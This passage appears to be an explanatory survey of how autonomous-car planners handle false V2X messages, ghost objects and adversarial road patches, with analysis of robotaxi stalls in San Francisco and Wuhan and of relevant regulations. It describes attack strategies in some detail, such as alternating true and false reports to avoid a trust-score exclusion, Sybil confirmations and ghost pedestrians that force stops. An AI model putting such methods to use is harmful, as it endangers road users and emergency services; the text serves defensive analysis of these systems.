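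In one simulation, a car turning left at a junction had misled the others about how aggressively it would drive. A car whose planner relied only on announcements drove into its path. A car with the new planner detected that the turning car wasn't braking and accelerated out of the way.

Chahine and colleagues also simulated a vehicle merging in front of another that had sent a message that it would make way. They ran 100 tests in which the message was false and 100 in which it was true, and counted a merge as risky if the vehicles came within 30% of the collision distance.

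| Information used | Risky, false promise | Risky, true promise | Crashes, true promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Observed movement only | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Both | 1% | 0% | 0% |

No test with a false promise ended in a crash. Ignoring messages was the only approach that caused crashes, which shows that distrust can be dangerous when most senders are honest. The difference between 1% and 2% is a single run and could easily be due to chance.

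The planner's success depends on having a good alternative to the announcement. In these tests, its list of alternatives included the liar's true intention. In an overtaking test where the alternatives were only approximate, it avoided a collision only with γ above 0.8. An attacker could also behave as announced until the last moment, much like the drivers who deceived the predictor in the left-turn study. Chahine and colleagues designed the planner for faulty messages and did not test an attacker who adapts to it.

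In newer systems, cars exchange intentions in ordinary language. *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested cars controlled by language models in 32 simulated scenarios. The average driving score was 35 out of 100 without cooperation, 56 with honest cooperation and 30 when message content was false. A defence that checked messages for harmful content and compared them with the car's own sensor data and other vehicles' reports restored the score to 51.

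### Detecting false messages without losing real warnings

The trust scores and the language-model defence are both forms of misbehaviour detection. A detector can test a message against physical limits, the sender's earlier messages, the receiver's sensors and reports from other vehicles. If the message fails, the detector can discard it, lower the sender's trust score or report the sender to an authority that can withdraw the sender's certificates.

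Some false messages are much easier to detect than others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses VeReMi, a public collection of simulated messages that includes random positions, random speeds, fixed positions, constant position shifts and delayed messages. A random position usually implies an impossible jump, but a constant shift of a few metres preserves the vehicle's real speed and acceleration, so a detector may need a sensor or another observer to notice it.

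Stricter detection also rejects more genuine messages. Suppose one emergency warning in 1,000 is false, and a detector rejects 95% of false warnings and 2% of real ones. Out of 100,000 warnings, it would reject 95 false ones and 1,998 real ones, about 21 real warnings for every false one. Many of those rejections would be harmless, because the car's sensors would detect the danger anyway. But V2X is most useful when the sensors can't detect the danger, and then the discarded warning may be the only one the car gets.

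In Medam's design, the car has 10 milliseconds to sort each message. It accepts normal messages, drops those with an invalid certificate or timestamp, and quarantines suspicious ones while the planner uses a safe default. Uncertain cases go to a roadside computer, which accepts a suspicious emergency warning if at least one independent vehicle confirms the danger and otherwise drops it.

This rule could fail when a warning is most valuable. The first car to reach an accident around a bend has no independent witness, so the system could drop its warning if anything about the message looks unusual. A Sybil attacker could also get around the rule by posing as several cars that confirm its false message.

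Trust scores can make such mistakes affect later warnings. *SAFE* (2026) examined an earlier scheme in which vehicles rate each other's warnings. When a reported event had changed, later vehicles gave the original sender negative ratings because they no longer found what it had described. In one simulation, the scheme blacklisted 11 of 14 vehicles in this way. An honest vehicle on the blacklist can no longer warn others about later events. The proposed correction collects more recent evidence, which reduced false blacklisting but required 2.3 to 5 times as many ratings.

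A planner can avoid some of this trade-off by responding in proportion to its confidence. If a warning is plausible but unconfirmed, the car could slow from 20 to 15 m/s instead of braking hard or ignoring it. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², this shortens its braking distance from 25 m to 14 m. If the warning is false, the car loses a few seconds, but an attacker who keeps sending such warnings can still slow everyone within radio range.

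## Planners that combine worst-case and probability-based reasoning

A car that slows a little for an unconfirmed warning combines probability-based and worst-case planning, because it treats the danger as uncertain but also prepares for the warning to be true. Several research planners combine the two more systematically, to avoid both the needless stops of a strict worst-case planner and the risks that a probability-based planner accepts by design.

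Researchers designed three of the planners below for ordinary uncertainty. There seem to be no published attacks on these three, so the weaknesses described here are inferences from how they work. Researchers designed the other three with attackers in mind and tested them against simulated attacks.

### Learning how hard another driver brakes

A car's tyres may let it brake at 8 m/s², but a cautious driver might never exceed 2 m/s². Over two seconds, an acceleration a changes the car's position by ½at², or 16 m at the physical limit and 4 m at the driver's usual limit. A planner that can assume the lower limit has much more road to use.

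Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty*, propose learning the lower figure by watching the other vehicle. At each time step, the planner

1. calculates the vehicle's acceleration from the change in its velocity since the last measurement;
2. finds a small region of a chosen shape, such as a rectangle, that contains every acceleration observed so far;
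3. computes the vehicle's reachable set as if the driver could do anything inside that region and nothing outside it;
4. plans a path that stays clear of the reachable set.

The result is a worst-case planner with a learned uncertainty set. It needs no training data and makes no assumption about how often the driver brakes hard.

The team ran 300 simulations in which a robot car 26 cm long had to reach a target while another vehicle crossed its path. They compared three planners that looked 2.5 seconds ahead. One used learned limits, one used the physical limits, and one assumed that the other vehicle would keep its current velocity.

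| Assumption about the other vehicle | Runs without a collision | Collision-free runs that reached the target in time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned limits | 100% | 100% |
| Physical limits | 98.3% | 65.1% |
| Constant velocity | 40.3% | 100% |

The physical limits caused some collisions because the reachable set left the car so little room that it hit the edge of the driving area. With a two-second horizon, this planner had no collisions either.

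With no collisions in 300 runs, we can be 95% confident only that the collision rate in such situations is below about 1%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee of safety, because the learned region does not cover everything the other vehicle might do. They also tested it on small robot cars, using very accurate positions from a motion-capture system.

### A gentle driver who brakes hard

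The planner assumes that a driver will stay within the limits of their past behaviour. An attacker can exploit this by driving gently and then braking hard.

In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, a 10 m gap was enough even if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. If the driver ahead never braked harder than 2 m/s², about 0.3 m would be enough, given the same half-second reaction time and brakes capable of 8 m/s². In the tests, the learned region began to widen one time step after the driving became aggressive, but this does not help a car that is already too close.

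An honest driver who has braked gently for an hour will still brake at 8 m/s² if a child runs into the road. A designer could therefore keep the physical limit for the vehicle directly ahead and use learned limits only for vehicles in other lanes.

The attacker can also widen the learned region with one hard tap on the brakes or one false speed. The simulations take measurements every quarter of a second, so an error of 1.5 m/s in a single reading looks like an acceleration of 6 m/s². An error of 3 m/s looks like 12 m/s², which is outside the physical limits, and the calculation in step 2 then has no solution unless other software discards the reading first.

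One version of the planner keeps every observation, so a single false reading about a vehicle makes the planner more cautious about that vehicle for the rest of the encounter. The other version uses only recent observations. With a memory of 30 readings, it would drop the false one after 7.5 seconds, but it would also drop all evidence of a driver's aggression if the driver then drove gently for that long.

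An attacker can therefore make the planner more cautious almost whenever they want, but if software removes impossible readings, the planner never becomes more cautious than one that uses the physical limits. In the simulations, the planner that uses the physical limits still reached its target in time in about two-thirds of its collision-free runs.

### An efficient plan with a safe way out

The 2020 highway planner by Brüdigam and colleagues makes two plans at every time step. The first uses a chance constraint and aims for good progress. The second is a backup trajectory that must be safe for every legal movement of the surrounding vehicles and end in a state where the car can remain safe, such as a standstill.

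The car carries out only the first command of the efficient plan, and only if a backup trajectory will still exist afterwards. Otherwise it follows the backup. The efficient plan may contain a risky manoeuvre several seconds ahead, because the car can still abandon it.

In 2022, Brüdigam and colleagues published a general version for linear systems, with a short proof that a backup always exists. Let X₀ be the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the car safe. Let x̄ be the state that the efficient command would produce without disturbances, and let W contain every possible disturbance w. The planner accepts the command only if

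x̄ + w is in X₀ for every w in W.

The proof then goes step by step:

1. The car starts in X₀.
2. If the command passes the test, the next state is in X₀ whatever the disturbance turns out to be.
3. If the command fails the test, or if the efficient planner finds no solution at all, the backup controller takes over. Its design guarantees that it keeps the car in X₀.
4. The next state is therefore in X₀ in either case, and the same argument applies again from there.

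Every state in X₀ satisfies the safety conditions, so the car never breaks them. The proof does not depend on the efficient planner's risk limit. A limit of 30% instead of 1% might make the car drive badly, with frequent switches to the backup, but the car would still be safe.

### When both plans use the same false data

The proof assumes that the planner has the car's true current state. If false data adds an error e to the state the planner uses, the car may end up at x̄ + w + e, which the planner never tested. The backup planner cannot detect the error if it uses the same data.

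Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop. The planner accepts each command as long as the vehicle will still be at least 25 m away afterwards. If a false message places the vehicle 5 m too far away, the car may start to brake with only 20 m left and hit the vehicle at 8.9 m/s (about 32 km/h). If the vehicle is missing from the data, the backup trajectory may lead straight through it.

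The backup does help when an attacker changes only the probabilities, as in the earlier cut-in example. If the cut-in is among the legal movements the backup planner considers, the car may pull alongside only if it could still get out of the way, no matter how low the predicted chance of a cut-in. If the set W is fixed, a false claim of accuracy would also have no effect on the backup.

A designer could protect the backup plan further by restricting it to the car's own sensors and making it treat hidden areas as possibly occupied. A false message that a junction is clear could then influence the efficient plan, but the car would not enter the junction without a way to stop or escape. The car would also lose much of the benefit of V2X at the junction. An attack on the sensors would still mislead both plans.

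An attacker can trigger the backup fairly easily, either by leaving the efficient planner without a solution or by leaving the car without a backup for its next step. Suppose a false message adds a pedestrian at the kerb 60 m ahead. The efficient planner may treat the chance that the pedestrian steps out as too small to matter. But if the backup planner counts stepping out as possible, the car has to slow down before it is within 25 m of the pedestrian.

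The car has 1.75 seconds to discover the mistake as it covers the first 35 m at 20 m/s, and its sensors may show in that time that nobody is there. The ghost pedestrian is more useful to an attacker in a place the sensors cannot see until the car is close.

### Imagining a hostile road user

If a planner must always have a backup trajectory, one ghost object can override every other consideration. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) describes a planner without hard requirements. It adds a fixed share of hostile predictions to the ordinary ones and chooses the plan with the lowest average cost.

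The predictions come from a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from recorded movements. To make a prediction, it starts with random noise and turns it, step by step, into a plausible path for each road user. These paths reflect ordinary behaviour, in which people rarely jaywalk or run red lights.

The software produces hostile behaviour by pushing each step towards a collision. It finds the road user whose predicted path comes closest to the car's candidate plan and steers that path towards the plan. The diffusion model still influences the result, so the hostile paths should remain realistic. The model needs no recordings of hostile behaviour, because the software alters the predicted paths while the car is driving.

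If w is the share of hostile predictions, the cost of a plan is

(1 − w) × average cost with ordinary predictions + w × average cost with hostile predictions.

For example, suppose w is 10%, the penalty for a collision is 100 points, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The delay penalties and collision chances below are made up.

| Plan | Delay cost | Collision chance, ordinary | Collision chance, hostile | Total cost |
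|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 0.5% | 60% | 6.45 |
| Slow down | 3 | 0% | 10% | 4 |
| Stop | 8 | 0% | 0% | 8 |

With ordinary predictions alone, the penalty for keeping speed would be only 0.5 points, and the car would not slow down. With the mixture, it slows down without stopping. A planner that used only the hostile predictions would stop, because the penalty for slowing down would then be 13 points.

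Zhao and Soatto added the method to an existing rule-based planner, which proposes a fixed number of candidate plans with different speeds and lane positions. They tested it with one jaywalker, several jaywalkers and a vehicle running a red light. They report that the planner coped with hostile behaviour without becoming too cautious when people behaved normally.

The fixed share would limit attacks on motion prediction. If an attacker lowered the ordinary collision chance in the example from 0.5% to zero, keeping speed would still carry a 6-point penalty and the car would still slow down. The method also seems well suited to the left-turn study, in which drivers planned to crash but the predictor forecast normal driving. It would include the crash in a fixed share of the cases considered, however normal the track looked.

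Like the other planners, it cannot account for a road user whom an attacker has removed from its data. The hostile paths also depend on the model's estimate of what is realistic, so they may omit a manoeuvre that it rates as nearly impossible.

An attacker can make the car cautious by adding a ghost pedestrian or by standing at the kerb. Because the hostile share w is fixed, it is the same for a person who has not moved for a minute as for one who has just arrived. But the planner weighs the possible collision against the delay, so the attacker may only slow the car down. How much the car slows depends on the penalties the designer sets for collisions and delay, and a high enough collision penalty will make it stop.

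### Bridging an injection with stored commands

The planners described so far cannot detect an attack. In *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2025) combine an attack detector with a controller that can work briefly without measurements. Their method is for computer-controlled systems in general, such as power grids and drones, and they did not test it on cars.

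The controller first plans as if there were no disturbances. A feedback rule then keeps steering the real system back towards this plan. If the disturbances have a known limit, the real system stays within a fixed distance of the plan, in a region called a tube. The plan must leave room for the whole tube. If the tube extends 0.2 m on each side, the planned path must keep an extra 0.2 m from every obstacle.

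False data receives one of two treatments, depending on its size:

- If a measurement is close to what the last plan predicted, the controller uses it. The tube is wide enough to absorb any false data of that size.
- If the measurement is too far from the prediction, the controller ignores it and carries out the next command from its last good plan.

The controller discards large false values, so the size of a false value does not matter. Xiao and colleagues prove that the system remains stable under such attacks, meaning that its deviation stays within a limit set by the disturbances. The proof holds only if the controller has stored enough commands to last until true measurements return.

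To calculate how many stored commands are needed, they treat the attack as a series of independent random events. If each measurement has a probability q of being false and large enough to exceed the threshold, the probability of j such measurements in a row is qʲ. With q = 15%, the probability of three in a row at any given moment is 0.3%. But in 10,000 measurements, runs of three or more would happen about 29 times, so three stored commands would not be enough. The probability of a run of eight or more over the whole period is about 0.2%, so seven stored commands would almost always be enough.

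A deliberate attacker does not have to behave like this. Someone who controls the channel can falsify every measurement for a minute, which makes a long run of false measurements certain. At ten commands per second, seven stored commands last 0.7 seconds, and the guarantee ends when they run out.

Stored commands are also riskier on a road than the proof implies. A car can predict its own speed and position fairly well for 0.7 seconds, but at 20 m/s it travels 14 m in that time and gets no new information about other road users. A possible improvement, suggested by the backup trajectory of Brüdigam and colleagues, is to have the stored commands always end in a standstill. They would then never run out, and a backup computed before the attack began would be based on true data. However, an attacker who kept injecting false data could stop the car.

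In the published design, one wildly false measurement can trigger the special mode, but this alone does little for an attacker. The controller follows its plan without feedback for one step instead of braking, then returns to normal with the next true measurement.

### Braking when the camera is unsure

A driver-assistance system can also use uncertainty in its perception as a warning. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to OpenPilot, an open-source system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane.

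OpenPilot's neural network estimates the left and right lane lines and a path to follow, and gives a confidence score for the lines. The planner averages the three, with more weight on the lines when confidence is high. In an earlier attack, researchers designed a patch that looks like dirt on the road and can lead the car out of its lane within a second. As the car approaches the patch, confidence in the lane lines falls, and OpenPilot relies more on the predicted path. The patch also bends that path, so OpenPilot's normal response to low confidence makes the attack more effective.

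The redesigned system changes its behaviour when confidence falls below a threshold:

- It estimates the uncertainty of each point on the lane lines. Part of this estimate comes from running the network 20 times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers differ.
- It moves both lines inwards by one standard deviation. Because uncertainty grows with distance, the remaining space narrows to a triangle ahead of the car.
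- It gives more weight to whichever line is less uncertain, and less weight to OpenPilot's original path.
- It uses the most confident of the last seven camera frames.
- It brakes as hard as it can to reduce its speed.

In a closed-loop simulation at 20 m/s, the patch pushed the original system 0.8 to 1.2 m off course, more than the 0.735 m needed to leave a motorway lane. The redesigned system drifted 0.1 to 0.4 m and stayed in its lane. Across different patches and positions, the redesign reduced the drift by 55% to 91%.

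The stored frames can explain only part of this improvement. Seven frames cover 0.35 seconds, or 7 m of road at 20 m/s. One of the patches was 96 m long, so after the first few metres every stored frame would also show the patch.

The test result shows that an attacker can trigger the cautious mode, because the patch lowers the confidence. An attacker who would previously have pushed the car out of its lane now makes it brake hard. This is usually a better outcome, but not if another car is following closely. Causing only the braking may also be easier, since the patch no longer has to bend the path in a particular direction. Ordinary dirt would probably not trigger the cautious mode, since Jiao and colleagues found that confidence stayed fairly steady on clean roads and with disturbances that did not affect the steering.

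The design also assumes that a misleading image makes the network less confident. The tests used the patch from the earlier attack, whose designers had no reason to keep confidence high. An attacker who knows the network could try to design a patch that bends the path but keeps the network's confidence above the threshold, so that the system never enters its cautious mode. Such a patch has not been tested.

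### Trust scores before fusion and planning

A car's confidence in its own camera does not measure the reliability of data from other vehicles. Redmill and Srinivasan (2025) built a complete system for handling shared detections, described in *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning*. The system decides which senders to trust, combines their data and then plans with a chance constraint.

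Each vehicle sends a list of detected objects, with an uncertainty for each, and an outline of the road area it sees as free. The receiver looks for contradictions between the vehicles' reports, as in the occupancy check described earlier, then compares the reports with its own view, which it always trusts. Each new sender starts with a score of 0.7, whereas the junction framework described earlier starts every vehicle at zero. Contradictions lower the score and consistent reports raise it, up to 0.9. The system permanently excludes any sender whose score falls below 0.5.

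The receiver merges the remaining detections, giving more weight to those with a smaller stated uncertainty, and discards any that are too uncertain. The planner then limits the total collision risk. In the T-junction tests, this limit was 10% over a two-second plan. The true risk should be lower, because the planner draws an ellipse around each vehicle that is larger than the vehicle. If the planner finds no acceptable plan, the car slows down along its current path, stopping if necessary.

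In one simulated attack, a hidden vehicle reported a ghost car that appeared to turn left across the victim's path. The system first detected a contradiction after about 6.3 seconds and excluded the attacker at about 7 seconds. In another test, a false report placed a ghost car near a real stationary vehicle just past a junction. The attacker's score rose at first because no other connected vehicle was in range to contradict the report. The score fell once a second vehicle arrived, and the system identified the attacker before the victim reached the junction. The victim then drove around the real vehicle as it had without the attack.

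These are single scenarios in which the ghost was present continuously. The method needs at least one honest vehicle whose view overlaps the attacker's. It handles added vehicles but not removed ones. Redmill and Srinivasan say that handling removed vehicles would require at least two honest vehicles with overlapping views. The system also wrongly suspected some honest vehicles in busier traffic, mainly because of errors in their object detection.

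### Small errors and occasional lies

The checks tolerate small errors, which honest vehicles also make. When a sender misreported its own position by less than 0.4 m, which also shifted the reported positions of everything it had sensed, the system usually did not detect the error. The planner's ellipse offers some protection against such shifts. It adds about 0.4 m of clearance beside the doors of a 2 m wide vehicle, but none at the corners.

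The sender also supplies the uncertainty of each detection, but the trust check compares positions, not uncertainties. As in the earlier example of false accuracy, a sender could shift an object by 0.35 m, claim great precision and largely determine the merged position. Claiming too much uncertainty would be less useful, because this system would probably discard the detection. However, the system may also discard an honest but uncertain report of a real vehicle.

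Redmill and Srinivasan leave attacks that come and go to future work, and their formula suggests that this is a serious gap. A contradiction changes a score t to

αt + (1 − α)pt,

and a consistent report changes it to

αt + (1 − α) × (t/p or 0.9, whichever is smaller),

where p is below 1 and α controls how slowly the score changes. With p = 0.8 and α = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, a contradiction multiplies the score by 0.9 and a consistent report multiplies it by 1.125 until the cap takes effect. A sender who always lies falls from 0.7 to below 0.5 after four contradictions. A sender who alternates between lies and truth goes from 0.7 to 0.63, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.72, and is never excluded.

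This calculation assumes one update per round. Several honest witnesses could lower the score several times in the same round. But a tracker that keeps objects through brief gaps might keep tracking a ghost even if the sender reports it only half the time.

The tests also show how a real driver can trigger the cautious mode. In one scenario, an oncoming driver swerved 0.4 to 0.6 m towards the victim's path. The planner found no acceptable plan in 1.75% of time steps, compared with 1.6% without the swerve. Larger swerves caused more of these failures, so the researchers limited swerves to 0.6 m. A driver who swerved farther could probably make the car slow down repeatedly, and no trust score would fall, because the driver had sent no messages.

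An insider can do the same with a ghost, but only until the system excludes the sender. In the T-junction test, the system excluded the sender about 0.7 seconds after the first contradiction. The attacker might then return under a new certificate and, unless the system can link it to the old one, start again with a score of 0.7.

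## What false stops and missed dangers mean for road safety

Most of the designs above slow or stop the car when there is doubt. The proofs behind them usually treat a standstill as safe, provided that other drivers behave legally. They don't cover a driver who runs into the stationary car, or an ambulance that can't get past it. Robotaxis have already stopped in traffic many times without an attacker, and those incidents show the harm a forced stop could do.

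### Braking in front of another car

Suppose a self-driving car and a human driver 20 m behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s, and a ghost object makes the self-driving car brake at 8 m/s². The human takes 1.5 seconds to react, during which the gap shrinks by 9 m, and then also brakes at 8 m/s². About 0.9 seconds later, the human's car hits the self-driving car at a relative speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h). If the self-driving car had slowed at 3 m/s² instead and the human had still braked at 8 m/s², the gap would have shrunk by only about 5 m in total.

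The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated needless braking by robotaxis. It lists four injuries and no deaths from hard-braking crashes involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The agency analysed 7,632 hard-braking events, according to findings quoted in *Cruise closes one robotaxi investigation with a recall*. If both figures cover the same driving, that is about one injury per 1,900 events. An attacker could cause more injuries per event by triggering the braking when somebody is following closely.

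In its recall notice, Cruise lists several causes of the braking, including a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead, which a ghost object would produce. A false prediction can have the same result. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reports that its software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcyclist approaching from behind and braked unnecessarily hard. NHTSA counted four crashes and three injuries in its investigation of Zoox, which had a fleet of only 258 vehicles.

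None of the Cruise immobilisations that NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or injury, but the agency found that the risk from a stationary car depends heavily on where it stops and how visible it is.

### Stopping without pulling over

The risk was greater in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped, many in the middle of the road. Police attributed this to a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road and who stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Nobody was reported injured, but videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis from behind.

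Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the likely cause was a breakdown in communication with Baidu's servers and that the cars should ideally have pulled over. China later suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

A minimal risk condition is the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition needs a minimum standard. A car arguably shouldn't count as level 4, the category for cars that need no human to take over, if it pauses in a live lane while waiting for remote help when a human driver would not.

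Pulling over is harder during an attack than during an ordinary fault. False objects can make the roadside look occupied, and a car whose position estimate may be wrong may have to stop in its lane, as happens with the LD³ detector.

### When hundreds of cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed, and wait until they get an answer.

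In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reports that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

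The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The assistants could therefore handle the planner's caution for one car at a time, but not for hundreds at once. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service earlier.

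In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). If each request took an assistant 30 seconds and 829 cars asked at once, the last car would get its answer after about six minutes, assuming all 70 assistants served only those cars. At that rate, the queue would keep growing if more than 140 requests arrived every minute.

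An attacker who caused many cars to request help could therefore also delay help for a car with a real emergency. More assistants would shorten the queue, but they might not free a car whose planner keeps it stopped. Waymo's cars can reject an assistant's advice, and Smith raises the possibility that the cars rejected every suggestion that night. If a car with a planner like Apollo's stopped between two boxes because of its required clearance, an assistant who could see that the lane was clear might still be unable to move it.

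### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences for the city. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. At the substation fire that had caused the power cut, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more engines. One public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

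Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. At a city hearing reported by The Voice of San Francisco, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted that wait with the 30 seconds the law requires.

The city recorded 42 incidents involving self-driving cars in ten hours, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and says that staff under pressure did not record every incident. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while SFMTA found at least four such cases.

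Waymo has since added alerts for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These changes address power cuts, but large crowds caused another failure on 4 July 2026. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show. After the show, stuck cars blocked key streets and trapped public shuttles. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of charge and had to be towed.

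Four days later, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders over several months. The agency told them to focus resources on the problem immediately, and planned to meet them by the end of July to hear their solutions. The letter set no penalties, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, although NHTSA said it would continue to use its enforcement powers.

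A stop that is safe for the passengers can be dangerous for someone several streets away. A planner that checks only for collisions does not account for that danger.

### Dangers the cars missed

The same letter describes the opposite failure, in which some driverless cars drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. On 4 July, at least two Waymo cars drove over lit fireworks, and one of the cars caught fire. Making planners less cautious would not fix these failures and could make them worse.

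A remote assistant can also wrongly tell a car that it is safe to proceed. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal crash investigator's finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. All seven companies Markey's office questioned had said their software would ignore dangerous advice. The case resembles the false "clear" report at the hidden junction, except that the sender was an honest employee. Using assistants to release cars from needless stops therefore creates another way for false reports of safety to reach the planner.

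### Has anyone attacked a planner on a public road?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using false sensor or V2V data to make a self-driving car stop or crash in public traffic. The attacks described in earlier sections took place in simulators, on recorded data, or in staged tests with the researchers' own vehicles. None of the stalls in San Francisco or Wuhan has been publicly linked to such an attack.

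People have deliberately stopped robotaxis in simpler ways. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cones were real, so the sensor data was true. The activists exploited the cars' response to an ordinary object, as the PlanFuzz study did with roadside boxes.

The lack of confirmed attacks is good evidence that they are not both common and destructive. It is weaker evidence that none has happened, because an attack that triggered a false alarm would look much like an ordinary malfunction. An NHTSA investigation into unexpected braking from 2022 to 2026 collected 1,182 reports, according to the agency's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). A few deliberate cases would be hard to find among so many. Outsiders also lack the data to look for them. For example, every company that Markey's office asked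 refused to say how often its remote assistants intervene.

### What rules and standards require

UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in countries that apply it. The European Union has required it for all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and keep monitoring for attacks after the cars are sold. The regulation's list of threats includes spoofed V2X messages, false satellite-navigation signals and Sybil attacks. The listed remedy for spoofed messages is to verify their authenticity and integrity, but an insider's false message passes that check.

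ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how engineers can assess such risks. They identify how an attack could cause harm, and rate how severe the harm would be and how feasible the attack is, for example by the time, expertise and equipment it needs. The standard doesn't prescribe particular defences.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly and still be unable to recognise an overturned lorry. The standard's term for this is "functional insufficiency", and developers who follow it are expected to look for the conditions that trigger such shortcomings. NHTSA's July letter uses the same term for the failure to handle emergency scenes, though it doesn't cite the standard.

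ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which makes roadside objects hard to classify. A car that stops needlessly between two boxes has a functional insufficiency, and nobody has broken into its software. But how often this happens depends on a person's intentions, which is the kind of question ISO/SAE 21434 addresses. If a developer gives the two standards to separate teams, one team could easily consider a flaw too rare to matter while the other doesn't consider it an attack.

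The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. By July 2026, NHTSA had begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles and to draft its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. In California, state agencies regulate robotaxis and cities have little power over them. SFMTA has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with the size of a company's fleet, because a larger fleet poses a greater risk to the whole road system.

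### Why a low failure rate is not enough

Developers commonly support a safety case with rates measured in ordinary traffic. At the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo representative said its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the city. That is important evidence about everyday safety, but it doesn't reflect attacks that haven't happened yet.

As with the isolated perception failures described earlier, an attacker may be able to create a condition that is rare in ordinary traffic. In the failure that led to a 2022 recall by Cruise, a safety feature braked hard in the middle of a left turn because the software predicted a severe head-on collision with an oncoming vehicle. This had happened only once in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. If an attacker could trigger the failure half the time by recreating the oncoming vehicle's movements, it would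 take two attempts on average. Another million ordinary left turns without a failure would lower the estimated failure rate but would not make the attack less likely to succeed.

The number of attacks depends on motive, opportunity and cost, which test driving doesn't measure. The feasibility ratings in ISO/SAE 21434 are more relevant, but they are expert judgements and can become outdated when somebody publishes a tool or finds cheaper equipment. A more useful test for a planner is to assume that the attack succeeds and measure how hard the car brakes, where it stops, how long it stays there and what else it does next.

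### Cheaper ways to cause harm

Someone who wants to injure a passenger or block a street could ram the car, throw something at it or park across the road instead of feeding false data to its planner. This is a strong reason to doubt that attackers would use false data against a single car, because precise attacks on perception need equipment, preparation and often knowledge of the victim's software, while a traffic cone costs a few dollars. False data might appeal to someone who wants the result to look like an accident, but few attackers are likely to need that.

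The reply is weaker for a fleet, because stopping 829 cars with cones would take 829 cones and many people. If all the cars run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against any of them, and each stopped car can hold up others. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told a hearing that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Human drivers would respond to the same obstacle differently, and some would probably find a way past.

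Even so, an attacker would usually have to bring false sensor data to each car or wait for the cars to arrive at one place. Information that the operator sends to the whole fleet reaches far more cars. Waymo's new power-cut notices, for example, let its cars cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. A false notice could presumably make many cars less cautious at once, although Waymo has not published details of how it protects the system.

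The Wuhan outage suggests that an attacker who wanted to stop a fleet today would have more success disrupting the operator's servers or network than deceiving individual planners. That could change if driverless cars began to use V2V messages in planning, because one sender could then reach every car within several hundred metres. Keeping remote assistants in reserve and making cars able to pull over without a network connection would limit the damage from either kind of attack, and from the stalls that already happen without an attacker.
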